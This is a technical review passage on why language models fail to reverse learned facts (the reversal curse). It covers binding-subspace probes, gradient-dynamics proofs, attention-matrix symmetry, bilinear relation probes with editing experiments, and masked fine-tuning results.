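A single label per pair is not enough when a text states several facts about each subject. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied stories with three subjects, four relations and twelve attributes. In one story, a boot, a radio and a chair are each made in one country, designed in another, exported to a third and banned in a fourth. If the radio is the second subject and "exported to" is the third relation, the country the radio is exported to, such as France, belongs in cell [2, 3] of a grid. The researchers tested whether the hidden state at "France" contains these two numbers.

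To find out, the team recorded the hidden states of the attributes at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then used partial least squares (PLS), a relative of PCA that takes the labels into account. If the rows of $H$ are the centred hidden states and the rows of $Y$ the centred cell numbers, the first PLS direction is the leading singular vector, on the hidden-state side, of

$$H^T Y$$

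PLS finds the directions that vary most closely with the cell numbers, whereas PCA uses the SVD of $H$ alone. PLS can therefore pick out a binding signal that accounts for little of the total variance. It can also find patterns by chance, so the team compared its results with those from random labels.

Two to five PLS directions were enough to predict both numbers well, and a plot of the first two showed the attributes arranged roughly in a grid. Across 13 ways of distributing relations among the subjects, the directions explained about 95% of the variance in the cell numbers ($R^2 \approx 0.95$). When the team fitted the directions on stories with some attributes removed or reordered and applied them to the original stories, or vice versa, $R^2$ was about 0.8. Relations with similar meanings also lay closer together, so the grid reflects more than order of mention.

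The models use this subspace to answer analogy queries such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in. Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's state step by step across the plane, and the model gave that attribute its highest score when the state was in the attribute's own cell. Disturbing the states within the subspace lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them within a random subspace of the same size had little or no effect. In the proposed mechanism, the model reads the relation number from "Perm" and the subject number from "Jose", combines them at the last token and looks for the attribute in that cell. Shifting either number changed the preferred answer as predicted.

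Dai and colleagues' evidence that different topics share one structure is less convincing. Directions fitted on stories about one topic, such as cities, transferred unevenly to others until the team added a correction vector to the hidden states. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, so the correction could encode the cell number. They acknowledge that this partly explains the improvement, since the correction alone sometimes predicted the cell better than the uncorrected states did.

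One of their tests goes from attribute to subject. The text stated where a nurse and a CEO lived, then gave the sex of the person living in each place. From the state at a word such as "female", the team could identify the right person in 95% of cases when the text agreed with occupational stereotypes and 94% when it contradicted them. The attribute's state therefore contains the information a reverse query needs. However, the experimenters extracted that information themselves, and the causal tests used only queries for attributes. Dai and colleagues also leave open how a model assigns the numbers when an entity changes role during a text. If Brad teaches Gary and Gary teaches Mike, Gary is an attribute in the first fact and the subject of the second, so he might keep one address or get two. Two addresses would be the prompt version of the inconsistency that Wang and Sun suspect in the weights.

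### Where the asymmetry lies

If a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" followed by the question "Which country is Paris the capital of?", the model already has a hidden state for each name from the sentence. Attention can find "France" by matching its label to the one on "Paris", then copy "France" as the answer. If the question is instead "What is the capital of France?", the model looks up the state for "France" first, but both states are still available.

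Without the statement in the prompt, "Paris is the capital of" produces a state for Paris but none for France. Attention has nothing to match, so the weights have to supply France from Paris alone. By the lookup-table argument, training on the forward order doesn't give the weights an entry that leads from Paris to France. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) similarly hypothesizes that the curse is a property of how models look up knowledge rather than a failure of reasoning.

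Models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, which also narrows the inconsistency hypothesis. To copy "France" from the prompt, a model must convert the state it built on reading the name into one that predicts it. The model learns this conversion from all kinds of text, and it works even for names the model has never seen. So having different vectors for reading and predicting a name doesn't in itself prevent reversal, as long as the model can access the state it built on reading the name. The difference matters more during training, because a step that teaches the model to predict "Paris" after "France" may not change the state it builds on reading "Paris".

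A model can't simply store in its weights the labels that make reversal easy in a prompt. The label for the second pair refers to Bob in one prompt and to someone else in the next, and the model only has to distinguish two or three pairs at a time. Permanent labels would have to be distinct for every entity, and the model would have to use the same label both when reading an entity's name and when predicting it.

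## Weight symmetry under left-to-right and two-way training

Even if a model used one vector for Paris both when reading the name and when predicting it, the weights connecting Paris with France could still work in only one direction. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that standard training produces such one-way weights in two simplified autoregressive models. (They are not the team that trained models on invented families.)

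### One training step in a bilinear model

In the simpler model, every token has a fixed random vector, which serves as both its input and its output vector. The model reads a single token $x$ and gives each possible next token $y$ the score $x^T\Theta y$. Training changes only the matrix $\Theta$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so the loss for "$x$, then $y$" is

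$$-\log p(y|x) = -x^T\Theta y + \log\sum_v \exp(x^T\Theta v)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $\Theta$ is $-xy^T$. The derivative of the second is $x\bar{v}^T$, where $\bar{v} = \sum_v p(v|x)\,v$ is the average token vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore adds

$$\Delta\Theta = \eta\, x\,(y-\bar{v})^T$$

Let $x$ be France and $y$ be Paris, and suppose that all token vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The forward and reverse scores then change by

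$$x^T\Delta\Theta\, y = \eta\,[1-p(y|x)], \qquad y^T\Delta\Theta\, x = \eta\,(y^Tx)\,(y-\bar{v})^Tx = 0$$

The forward score keeps rising until the model is certain of the answer. The reverse score stays where it was, because $y^Tx$ is zero.

Learning other facts in both orders doesn't teach the model to make $\Theta$ symmetric for a fact it sees in only one order. Zhu and colleagues tested this by including $n-1$ pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. Each training step changes only the scores for the token that the model has just read. No training example starts with Paris, so training on the other pairs doesn't change the score for France after Paris. Starting from a symmetric $\Theta$ wouldn't help either, because the training step on the forward pair breaks the symmetry.

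Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so the reverse score does drift a little. The theorem bounds this drift. If $L$ is the average training loss and $L^{rev}$ is the loss on the one reverse query, then at every time $t$

$$\frac{L^{rev}(t)}{L^{rev}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the training loss can fall to a millionth of its starting value while the reverse loss stays at or above 87% of its starting value. The result holds with high probability for gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The initial weights must either be small and random or come from pretraining that gives the right answer for each pair between half and twice the chance probability.

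The number of dimensions in the vectors must also be at least proportional to $n^4m^2/\epsilon^2$ for a vocabulary of $m$ tokens. With 100 pairs and 800 tokens, the formal bound is more than $10^{22}$ dimensions, so it doesn't cover any real model. According to Zhu and colleagues, a number on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size is enough in practice, and their models still failed to reverse facts when the embeddings were small.

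The assumption of nearly perpendicular vectors matters more. Suppose the vectors for France and Paris have a dot product of 0.8 and $\bar{v}$ is negligible, as it is when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A forward step then raises the reverse score for France by $0.64\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for the forward score. It raises the score for repeating "Paris" by $0.8\eta$, but does not change the scores for unrelated names. If the vectors are similar, forward training alone would thus give the model a weak reverse association. Names that often occur together tend to have similar embeddings, so the assumption is least likely to hold for pairs like France and Paris.

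A different loss function could force symmetry by also rewarding "B, then A" whenever the text contains "A, then B". Zhu and colleagues point out that such a loss would teach a model to write "tall is John" if it trained on "John is tall".

### The theorem for a one-layer transformer

The second model has one attention layer and no MLP. It learns three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The model predicts the third token from the arrow's position. Zhu and colleagues assume the arrow doesn't attend to itself, so all its attention goes to the first token.

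They then combine the layer's value and output weights with the embeddings to form a table $Y$, with a row for each token the model can read and a column for each token it can predict. The model's prediction depends on a single row:

$$p(x_3|x_1,x_2) = \frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,x_3})}{\sum_v \exp(Y_{x_1,v})}$$

A training step on "France → Paris" raises the entry for Paris in the row for France and lowers the other entries in that row. The reverse query uses the row for Paris, which the step doesn't change.

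The theorem assumes that the table starts at zero, that the model trains on one sentence at a time, and that the vocabulary size $M$ is much greater than 100. The learning rate $\eta$ must be below 1 but well above $M^{-0.99}$. After enough steps $t$ on $N$ training sentences, the probability of the right answer in the trained direction is at least

$$1-(M-1)\left(\frac{M\eta t}{N}\right)^{-c}$$

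for some positive constant $c$, and so approaches 1. For a fact that the model has seen in only one direction, the probability of the right reverse answer never exceeds $1/M$, which is a random guess.

This proof treats each entry of the table as a separate number. A real transformer computes all the entries from shared embeddings and weights, so changing one entry can change others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but found only a weak link between the two directions in their experiments. The proof also relies on each test name appearing in only one training sentence, which leaves the name's row at zero. In ordinary text, many sentences begin with "Paris", so its row would change, but the change would favour France only if the text connected the two.

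A more serious limitation is that the formula no longer contains the relation token $x_2$, so the model makes the same prediction after "Paris →" as after "Paris ←". It can't represent that one arrow is the inverse of the other, so it couldn't learn this rule from any number of examples. The theorem explains why the model doesn't reverse facts automatically, but it can't show that a model able to represent the rule would fail to learn it.

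### Tests on deeper models

Zhu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, which can use the relation token. In the main experiment, a 24-layer model with a vocabulary of 800 learned 140 pairs of tokens in both directions and 60 in one direction. After 3,000 passes over the data, it predicted the training sentences almost perfectly. Its average performance on the 60 reverse queries, over ten runs, was no better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

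The team then gave the model one name at a time and recorded its score for the partner, the closest equivalent of an entry in $Y$. The scores were large for every direction the model had trained on and close to zero for the untrained directions. The failure persisted with 12 or 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, names of up to three tokens, three ways of handling position, and frozen embeddings.

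The embeddings of different names stayed nearly perpendicular, as the theory assumes. This is unsurprising for arbitrary tokens that each appear in one or two short sentences, and the result does not show how a model behaves when names share contexts. The experiments also used a single pair of inverse relations and few facts, so a model could do well on the training set by memorising each sentence.

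Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Each text stated that A has a relation to B, then gave B and the inverse relation, and the model had to supply A. However, A was always the first token of the text, so the model could answer correctly by copying that token.

### How training shapes the query-key matrix

Zhu and colleagues studied only autoregressive models. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared them with models trained on text in both directions. They looked at the weights that determine attention rather than those that hold the table $Y$. When position $i$ attends to position $j$, the score before the softmax is

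$$x_i^T W_{qk}\, x_j, \qquad W_{qk} = W_qW_k^T$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the query and key matrices. If $W_{qk}$ is symmetric, two hidden states get the same score whichever one is receiving information.

The update to this matrix follows from the chain rule. Changing $W_{qk}$ changes the score by $x_ix_j^T$, and changing the score changes the loss by some number $\beta_{ij}$, which depends on how much token $j$ helps to predict token $i$. Summing over all pairs gives

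$$\Delta W_{qk} \propto \sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j^T$$

Here $i$ is the predicted token and $j$ is part of its context. The derivation leaves out the softmax. It also treats $W_{qk}$ as if training updated it directly, but training updates $W_q$ and $W_k$, which adds matrix factors to each term.

In two-way training, France can help to predict Paris and Paris can help to predict France. Together they contribute

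$$\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j^T + \beta_{ji}\,x_jx_i^T$$

This is symmetric if $\beta_{ij} = \beta_{ji}$. Saponati and colleagues assume that the two values are close, reasoning that predicting either token from the other should be a similar task. That is plausible for words in a fixed phrase, but less so for Monet and France, since Monet is associated with one country and France with millions of people.

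Masked language models don't predict every token, which weakens the effect. Saponati and colleagues count a pair as symmetric only if both tokens are among the 15% to 30% that the model has to predict, and estimate that about 25% of updates qualify. This may be an overestimate, because a hidden word usually enters the first layer as a mask token, so the update there contains the mask's vector instead of the word's. The two updates for France and Paris can approach each other's transposes only in later layers, where the state at the masked position may come to resemble the hidden word.

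In left-to-right training, the later token never helps to predict the earlier one, so only one of the two terms appears. Saponati and colleagues also argue that $W_{qk}$ should develop more columns than rows with unusually large entries, which they call directionality. A large column means that one coordinate of the attended token's state strongly influences attention. Their proof assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than they are predicted. But every pair of positions contains one context token and one predicted token, so the totals are equal, and the assumption can hold only if a minority of tokens are predicted much more often than they serve as context. The case for directionality therefore depends more on measurements than on the proof.

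### Symmetry and directionality scores

To measure symmetry, Saponati and colleagues split a matrix $M$ into a symmetric part $M_s = \tfrac12(M+M^T)$ and a skew-symmetric part $M_n = \tfrac12(M-M^T)$, then compare their sizes:

$$s = \frac{\|M_s\|^2-\|M_n\|^2}{\|M\|^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit the range of −1 to 1 that they state.) The score equals the cosine similarity between $M$ and its transpose. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 if swapping rows and columns reverses every sign, and close to 0 for a large random matrix.

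For directionality, they add up the lengths of all rows that are unusually long, $\bar{r}$, and do the same for columns, $\bar{c}$. The score is

$$d = \frac{\bar{r}-\bar{c}}{\bar{r}+\bar{c}}$$

It ranges from −1, if only columns stand out, to 1, if only rows do.

Saponati and colleagues calculated both scores for every layer of many pretrained models and took the median for each model. Models trained in both directions, including BERT and ModernBERT, were more symmetric than autoregressive models such as GPT, LLaMA3, Phi and Mistral, which showed stronger directionality. Both differences also appeared in models for images and audio.

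Pretrained models differ in data and design as well as training objective, so the team also trained 12-layer transformers with each objective on the same three text collections. The scores started near zero and then diverged as predicted. In the two-way models, late layers became more symmetric than early ones, while the middle layers of the autoregressive models became strongly skew-symmetric. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the autoregressive models also use a causal mask.

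Symmetry also seems to help two-way training. When Saponati and colleagues initialized $W_{qk}$ to be symmetric, 12-layer models reached the final loss of ordinarily initialized models 20% sooner on Wikipedia and 35% sooner on a web collection, but no sooner on a set of online comments. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those in the ordinary models.

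### From attention to recall

The two studies concern different weights, so they don't together show that left-to-right training causes the reversal curse by making weights asymmetric. In Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model, the one-way link is in $Y$, which determines what the model predicts from the token it attends to. The query-key matrix has no effect on the result, because the arrow has only one token to attend to. The model would therefore still answer the reverse query at chance if that matrix were perfectly symmetric.

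The same is true of a full-sized model completing "Paris is the capital of", because the prompt contains no "France" to attend to, however symmetric the query-key matrix is. Conversely, LLaMA can reverse facts stated in the prompt even though its attention matrices are directional.

The link between $W_{qk}$ and a particular fact is also weak during training. In "The capital of France is Paris", an autoregressive model predicts "Paris" from the state at the previous word, "is". Learning this prediction therefore changes how strongly "is" attends to "France", and the update contains no product of the vectors for Paris and France. In addition, Saponati and colleagues scored the sum of $W_{qk}$ over all heads in a layer. If one head contributes $pf^T$ and another $fp^T$, the sum is symmetric even though each head works in only one direction.

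Even if researchers could apply a symmetry score to the weights that store facts, it would not settle the matter. Of the toy memories in the first section, $p'f^T + f'p^T$ scores 0 but answers both queries, while the identity matrix scores 1 and answers neither. If each vector has a single nonzero entry, even the one-way memory $pf^T$ has a directionality score of 0. That score detects whether a few rows or columns dominate, not whether facts are stored one way.

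The two derivations share the form of the update. A step that teaches a model to predict $y$ from $x$ adds an outer product of two vectors, and the transpose of that product is a separate term that only another prediction can supply. Two-way training can supply both terms from one sentence by hiding each name in turn. The resulting matrix may be symmetric, like $pf^T + fp^T$, but training has still written two entries. Supplying both terms doesn't fully explain reversal in masked diffusion models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that recovering A in "A is B" doesn't by itself teach a model to complete "B is".

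### What depth could change

In the one-layer theorem, facts can't influence one another because each name has its own row. A deeper model can pass many names through the same weights. If training on pairs seen in both orders led those weights to move a code from one part of a hidden state to another, as in the variant construction with shared embeddings, the same operation could also work for a pair seen in only one order. The gradient for a single fact would still be one-sided, but the answer to the reverse query would no longer depend on that gradient alone.

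In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained models on "A → B" and "B → C" and tested whether the models could get directly from A to C. The models failed when each entity had an unrelated token, as a similar theorem predicts. When the three entities in each chain had a token in common, like a shared serial number, the models could get from A to C in new chains.

The 48-layer result shows that depth alone isn't enough, at least with 140 two-way examples and arbitrary names. It doesn't show that autoregressive training always produces one-way storage. A small autoregressive model trained on family relations learns to reverse facts it has seen in only one direction.

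## Reverse facts by matrix transpose in a model of family relations

In *Bilinear Relational Structure Fixes Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained this model on 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members, related in the same way. Two couples each have a son and a daughter. One couple's son marries the other couple's daughter, and they also have a son and a daughter.

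Among the Scott Walls, for example, Emily and Curtis are the parents of Jacob and Brenda. Such facts appear in the training text as short sentences like "Curtis Scott Wall son Jacob Scott Wall", meaning that Curtis's son is Jacob. Each family has 36 facts covering eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister).

For 500 families, the text contains all 36 facts. For the other 500, including the Scott Walls, it omits the 12 father and mother facts, and the model is tested on these. The training text therefore includes the fact that Curtis is Jacob's father only in its reverse form, that Curtis's son is Jacob. Recovering the omitted facts takes slightly more than reversal, because Jacob is also Emily's son. To tell the father from the mother, the model needs the information that Curtis is a man, which it can learn from "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott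 Wall".

### The effect of weight decay

Kim and colleagues used autoregressive transformers with 12 layers, 896-dimensional hidden states and about 206 million parameters. They trained 27 of them, combining nine strengths of weight decay with three random seeds. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\delta)\,w - \eta g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the decay strength and $g$ is the gradient after the optimiser rescales it. A weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. With $\delta = 1$ and the experiment's highest learning rate, 0.0003, an unused weight would halve in about 2,300 steps.

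All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those with a weight decay below 1 consistently failed on the omitted facts. At higher weight decay, some models inferred almost all the omitted facts, while others still failed. The team compared successful models, which scored above 98%, with failed ones, which scored below 40%. Even a score near 40% may involve little reversal, because a model that knew only which three men in a family are fathers would be right a third of the time.

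Kim and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours learning a general structure over memorising each fact. This is plausible, since separate entries for "son" and "father" require two sets of weights, and the decay shrinks both. But strong decay evidently isn't enough, because the outcome also depended on the random seed.

### Three descriptions of a relation

To find out how the successful models differed, Kim and colleagues tried three ways of describing a relation $r$. In the formulas below, $s$ and $o$ are the hidden states, after the same layer, at the last tokens of the subject's name and the attribute's name. The vector $o_L$ is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the attribute.

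| Probe | Description of the relation | Reverse relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $o_L \approx W_r s + b_r$ | inverse of the map |
| Translational | $o \approx s + v_r$ | $-v_r$ |
| Bilinear | $s^T M_r\, o$ is high if the fact is true | $M_r^T$ |

The linear probe is the linear relational map discussed earlier. The translational probe adds the same vector $v_r$, the average of $o - s$ over the known facts, to every subject's state. It can't describe "father" exactly, because Jacob and Brenda have the same father, and adding $v_r$ to their states would give the same result only if those states were identical.

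The bilinear probe comes from RESCAL, a method for databases of facts described in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015). RESCAL gives each entity one vector, whatever its role, and each relation a matrix. It learns the vectors and matrices together, whereas Kim and colleagues took the vectors from the transformer and fitted only the matrices.

They used 125 of the fully described families, or 1,250 people, for this. Let the rows of $A$ be these people's hidden states, and let $X_r$ be a table with a 1 for every pair that has the relation and a 0 elsewhere. The fit minimises

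$$\tfrac12\|X_r - AM_rA^T\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|M_r\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large entries. Solving directly for all 896 × 896 entries of $M_r$ would mean inverting a matrix with about 800,000 rows. With the SVD $A = U\Sigma V^T$, each entry has its own simple solution:

$$M_r = V\,[P \odot (U^TX_rU)]\,V^T, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2+\lambda}$$

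The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is large, $P_{ij}$ is close to $1/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, as in an ordinary inverse. If the product is small, $P_{ij}$ goes to zero instead of magnifying errors. This is a more gradual version of the cut-off that Chanin and colleagues applied to their inverse. The SVD here is only a way to calculate the fit. Its singular vectors describe the hidden states and don't by themselves show whether the model stores facts symmetrically.

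Kim and colleagues then tested the matrices on 125 other families. A probe that used the family and the relation but not the subject would score one third because, for "husband", for example, it would pick at random among the family's three husbands.

In the successful models, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers and peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9. This probe worked for all eight relations, while the translational probe worked only for husbands and wives. The linear probe's accuracy stayed near or below one third, and using up to 500 examples per relation instead of ten didn't improve it.

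The probes found no consistent structure in the failed models, even though these models had learned all 36 facts about the families in the test, including both directions of each marriage. They therefore had answer symmetry for these facts without any sign of a bilinear structure, as we would expect if they stored each direction separately. Some failed models had accurate linear maps for particular relations, so an accurate forward map does not indicate that a model can reverse the relation.

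### The transpose and composition tests

Let $e$, $c$ and $j$ be perpendicular vectors of length one for Emily, Curtis and Jacob. The matrices for two facts about them are

$$M_{\text{husband}} = ec^T, \qquad M_{\text{mother}} = je^T$$

The matrix $M_{\text{husband}} = ec^T$ gives a score of $e^TM_{\text{husband}}\,c = 1$ to the fact that Emily's husband is Curtis. Its transpose, $ce^T$, gives the same score to the fact that Curtis's wife is Emily. Since $s^TMo = o^TM^Ts$ for any matrix $M$ and any vectors $s$ and $o$, transposing is a fixed operation of the kind that map symmetry requires.

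Multiplying two matrices gives a third relation. Jacob's father is his mother's husband, and accordingly

$$M_{\text{mother}}M_{\text{husband}} = je^T\,ec^T = jc^T = M_{\text{father}}$$

(Kim and colleagues write the product in the opposite order, which suits matrices that act on a column vector but not the score $s^TM_ro$.)

The team tested whether the fitted matrices follow these rules. They used the transposed husband matrix to find wives and the transposed wife matrix to find husbands, and did the same with brothers and sisters. They also used products of matrices to find fathers, mothers, sons and daughters. Accuracy on both tests was high in the successful models, peaking in layers 6 to 9, and low in every layer of the failed models.

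However, the fitting method almost guarantees the transpose result. If Curtis is Emily's husband, Emily is Curtis's wife, so the table for "wife" is the transpose of the table for "husband". The same matrix of hidden states, $A$, appears on both sides of the fit, and $P$ is symmetric. It follows that

$$M_{\text{wife}} = M_{\text{husband}}^T$$

whenever the two fits use the same $\lambda$. This would be true even if the hidden states were random numbers. It also applies to brothers and sisters, because every couple has one child of each sex. The transposed husband matrix therefore finds wives about as well as the wife matrix does, and the test adds little to the original probe results.

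A more demanding version would record separate hidden states for people as subjects, $A$, and as attributes, $B$, and fit $AM_rB^T$. The transpose rule would then hold only if the two sets of states were suitably related. Testing the father and mother matrices would also help, since the models had to infer these relations. Kim and colleagues did not transpose these matrices, and they fitted and tested every probe on families whose father and mother facts were in the training text.

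The composition test is more informative. When $\lambda$ is negligible, the fit gives $M_r = A^{\dagger}X_r(A^{\dagger})^T$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$. Multiplying two such matrices gives

$$M_{\text{mother}}M_{\text{husband}} = A^{\dagger}X_{\text{mother}}\,(U\Sigma^{-2}U^T)\,X_{\text{husband}}(A^{\dagger})^T$$

The father matrix has the same form without the bracketed factor, because $X_{\text{mother}}X_{\text{husband}} = X_{\text{father}}$. That factor could mix up the mothers who link the children to the fathers. It does little harm if the hidden states vary about equally in the directions that identify people, but the fit doesn't guarantee this.

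Even a bilinear matrix that passes both tests may not describe how the model computes its answers. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports 81.1% accuracy for a bilinear probe on a transformer's entity embeddings, but its main explanation is that the transformer relates entities by adding a vector. Kim and colleagues also constructed their matrices themselves, and the model need not multiply by them.

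### Edits that spread to related facts

The editing experiments give more direct evidence, because they depend on the model's answers. In each of 50 edits per model, Kim and colleagues replaced one woman's husband with someone else who had the same family name. They fine-tuned only the second MLP matrix of one layer on this single fact, and repeated the edit separately for each of the 12 layers. They then asked the model for the new husband's wife and children, and for the father of the woman's children.

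Both kinds of model learned the new husband in every case. In the failed models, none of the related answers changed to match, much as ROME edits did not change the answer to the reverse query. In the successful models, the related answers usually changed too, and unrelated facts were more likely to stay the same.

The edited families were among those with all 36 facts in the training text, so the failed models had learned both the husband and the wife facts, and changing one left the other in place. In the successful models, one edit changed the answers in both directions, which is the study's best evidence that the two directions share stored information.

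Relatives have the same family name, which may have helped by making their keys in the MLP overlap. But this can't explain why the two kinds of model behaved differently, since their families had the same names.

Across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$). This correlation could largely reflect the gap between two groups of models, and it doesn't establish that the bilinear structure makes edits spread. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, earlier than the layers where the structure was strongest. Kim and colleagues infer that an edit has to change a person's representation while the model is still forming it. To test this, a researcher could disturb the states in layers 6 to 9 along the directions the probe uses and check whether the related answers stop changing.

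An edit should also spread to related facts only if the rule linking them holds. In these families, the mother's husband is always the father, so changing the husband should change the father, but in real life a woman's new husband doesn't become the father of her existing children. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that an edit changing the current US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump might also rewrite facts about 2020 to 2024.

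### Families with the same shape

Because all the family trees are identical, the models might infer the omitted facts without reversing any individual fact. Suppose that each person's hidden state is the sum of a family code $f$ and a code $q$ for one of the ten places in the tree. If the two kinds of code occupy perpendicular subspaces, a relation matrix could give the score

$$s^TM_ro = f_s^TFf_o + q_s^TQ_rq_o$$

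The first term checks that both people belong to the same family, and the second checks that their places in the tree have the right relation. From the 24 facts about the Scott Walls, the model could work out Jacob's place, then find his father with a rule learned from the 500 complete families. This would also explain why matrices fitted on some families work on others. The published tests don't distinguish this explanation from a more general ability to reverse facts.

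The training text is also less one-sided than the omitted facts suggest, because each document contains all the sentences about one family in random order. "Jacob" therefore often comes before "Curtis" in the document, even though no sentence names Curtis as Jacob's father. This means the model is trained to predict Curtis's name when Jacob's has already appeared, unlike the models trained on Berglund and colleagues' separate statements.

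Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested inverse relations without a repeated family tree. In one experiment, two actions such as "left" and "right" linked 1,024 states at random, and each action undid the other. They trained small transformers on two-step sequences and withheld 5% of the individual steps. The models could infer every withheld step by reversing one they had seen.

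When the input showed the state after the first step, the models learned the training data perfectly but inferred almost none of the withheld steps. Larger models, more states or longer training didn't help. When Detkov and Thomson hid that state, the models inferred at least 93% of the withheld steps from the same sequences, possibly because a model then has to use its own result from the first step as the starting point for the second. This would encourage it to represent a state the same way whether it predicts or reads it, as in the toy model with a single vector per entity.

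Ordinary training failed in this experiment, whereas Kim and colleagues succeeded with it. Detkov and Thomson tried to fix the failure by varying model size, number of states and training time, so it remains unclear whether strong weight decay would have helped. Kim and colleagues' families also had several interlocking relations, which give a model more ways to infer a missing fact.

Hiding the intermediate state worked much less well when parents could have more than one child. In a family tree where every parent had a single child, the models inferred 99% of the withheld facts. Adding a 10% chance of a second child reduced this to 63%, and a chance of 75% or more reduced it to at most 3%. In Kim and colleagues' dataset, each couple had one son and one daughter, so every question had a single right answer. Their results may therefore not extend to families of varying size.

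The amount of evidence for a rule also matters. In another of Detkov and Thomson's experiments, one action always had the same effect as two others in succession, and success rose from 2% with 31 training examples of the rule to 93% with 922. Kim and colleagues' models learned from 500 complete families, whereas ordinary text may state few facts of a given kind in both directions.

### Tests on pretrained models

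Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts from Wikidata about 512 people, whose names they changed. When the sentences named everyone involved, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models inferred on average about 1% of the withheld facts for inverse and composed relations. Sentences that left out the middle person, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", raised success to 45% for successors and predecessors, which are exact inverses. Neither wording worked for parents and children. The parents in this dataset had 2.5 children on average.

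These experiments tested answers, not the structure of the hidden states. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) fitted bilinear matrices as a probe of the hidden states of three pretrained models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, ModernBERT and the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B. They used common nouns with relations such as kind (a robin is a bird) and part (a leg is part of a body). The probe had to name the relation between two nouns, and the reverse relation when the nouns were swapped. The team never fitted the probe to the same pair in both orders, so the fit didn't automatically make one matrix the transpose of another.

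The score was the share of pairs for which both answers were right, minus the same share for probes trained on random vectors. The highest score was 0.18, for LLaMA on the relation from a noun to a more general one, such as "robin" to "bird". For parts and wholes, no model scored above 0.07.

These low scores are only weak evidence against map symmetry, because the probe often failed to recognise the relation even in the original order. The test was also hard because it used only nouns that were absent from the fitting data, and because a noun can have many more general or more specific terms. The main results come from the last layer, while Kim and colleagues found the strongest structure in the middle layers. Cao and colleagues excluded names such as "France" and "Paris", so they did not test whether pretrained models have a bilinear structure for facts about particular people and places.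 Kim and colleagues think it unlikely that a large model encodes all its knowledge with a single geometry.

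## Masked training and separate entries for each direction

Training with strong weight decay on hundreds of fully described families taught Kim and colleagues' models to reverse facts. Another approach changes what a model predicts during training, so that a sentence about France and Paris also trains it to predict France from Paris. This can raise reverse accuracy considerably. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry looked inside models trained this way and concluded that the models probably store each direction separately.

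### Masked copies in the context

Masked language models already train in both directions. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned BERT was about 99% accurate in the reverse direction on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, where GPT-3 had scored close to zero. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 study turned the test into a classification task, so BERT never had to write a name.

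Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, gave autoregressive models similar practice without removing the causal mask. They borrowed the idea from masked diffusion language models, the subject of the next section. Each training example starts with a copy of a text in which a special token replaces a random share of the words, between 5% and 95%. An instruction asks the model to restore the original, and the complete text follows. The loss is

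$$-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p(s_t\,|\,s_{<t})$$

where $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the whole example, and $m_t$ is 1 in the complete text and 0 before it. Suppose the text introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time" and the copy hides her name. The model then sees the title before it has to write the name, so it practises the reverse query while still reading from left to right.

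Two of their tests used 100 biographies of invented people and 94 Wikipedia articles about recent events. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the share of words in the right answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
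| Ordinary, with paraphrases | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Masked copies | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |

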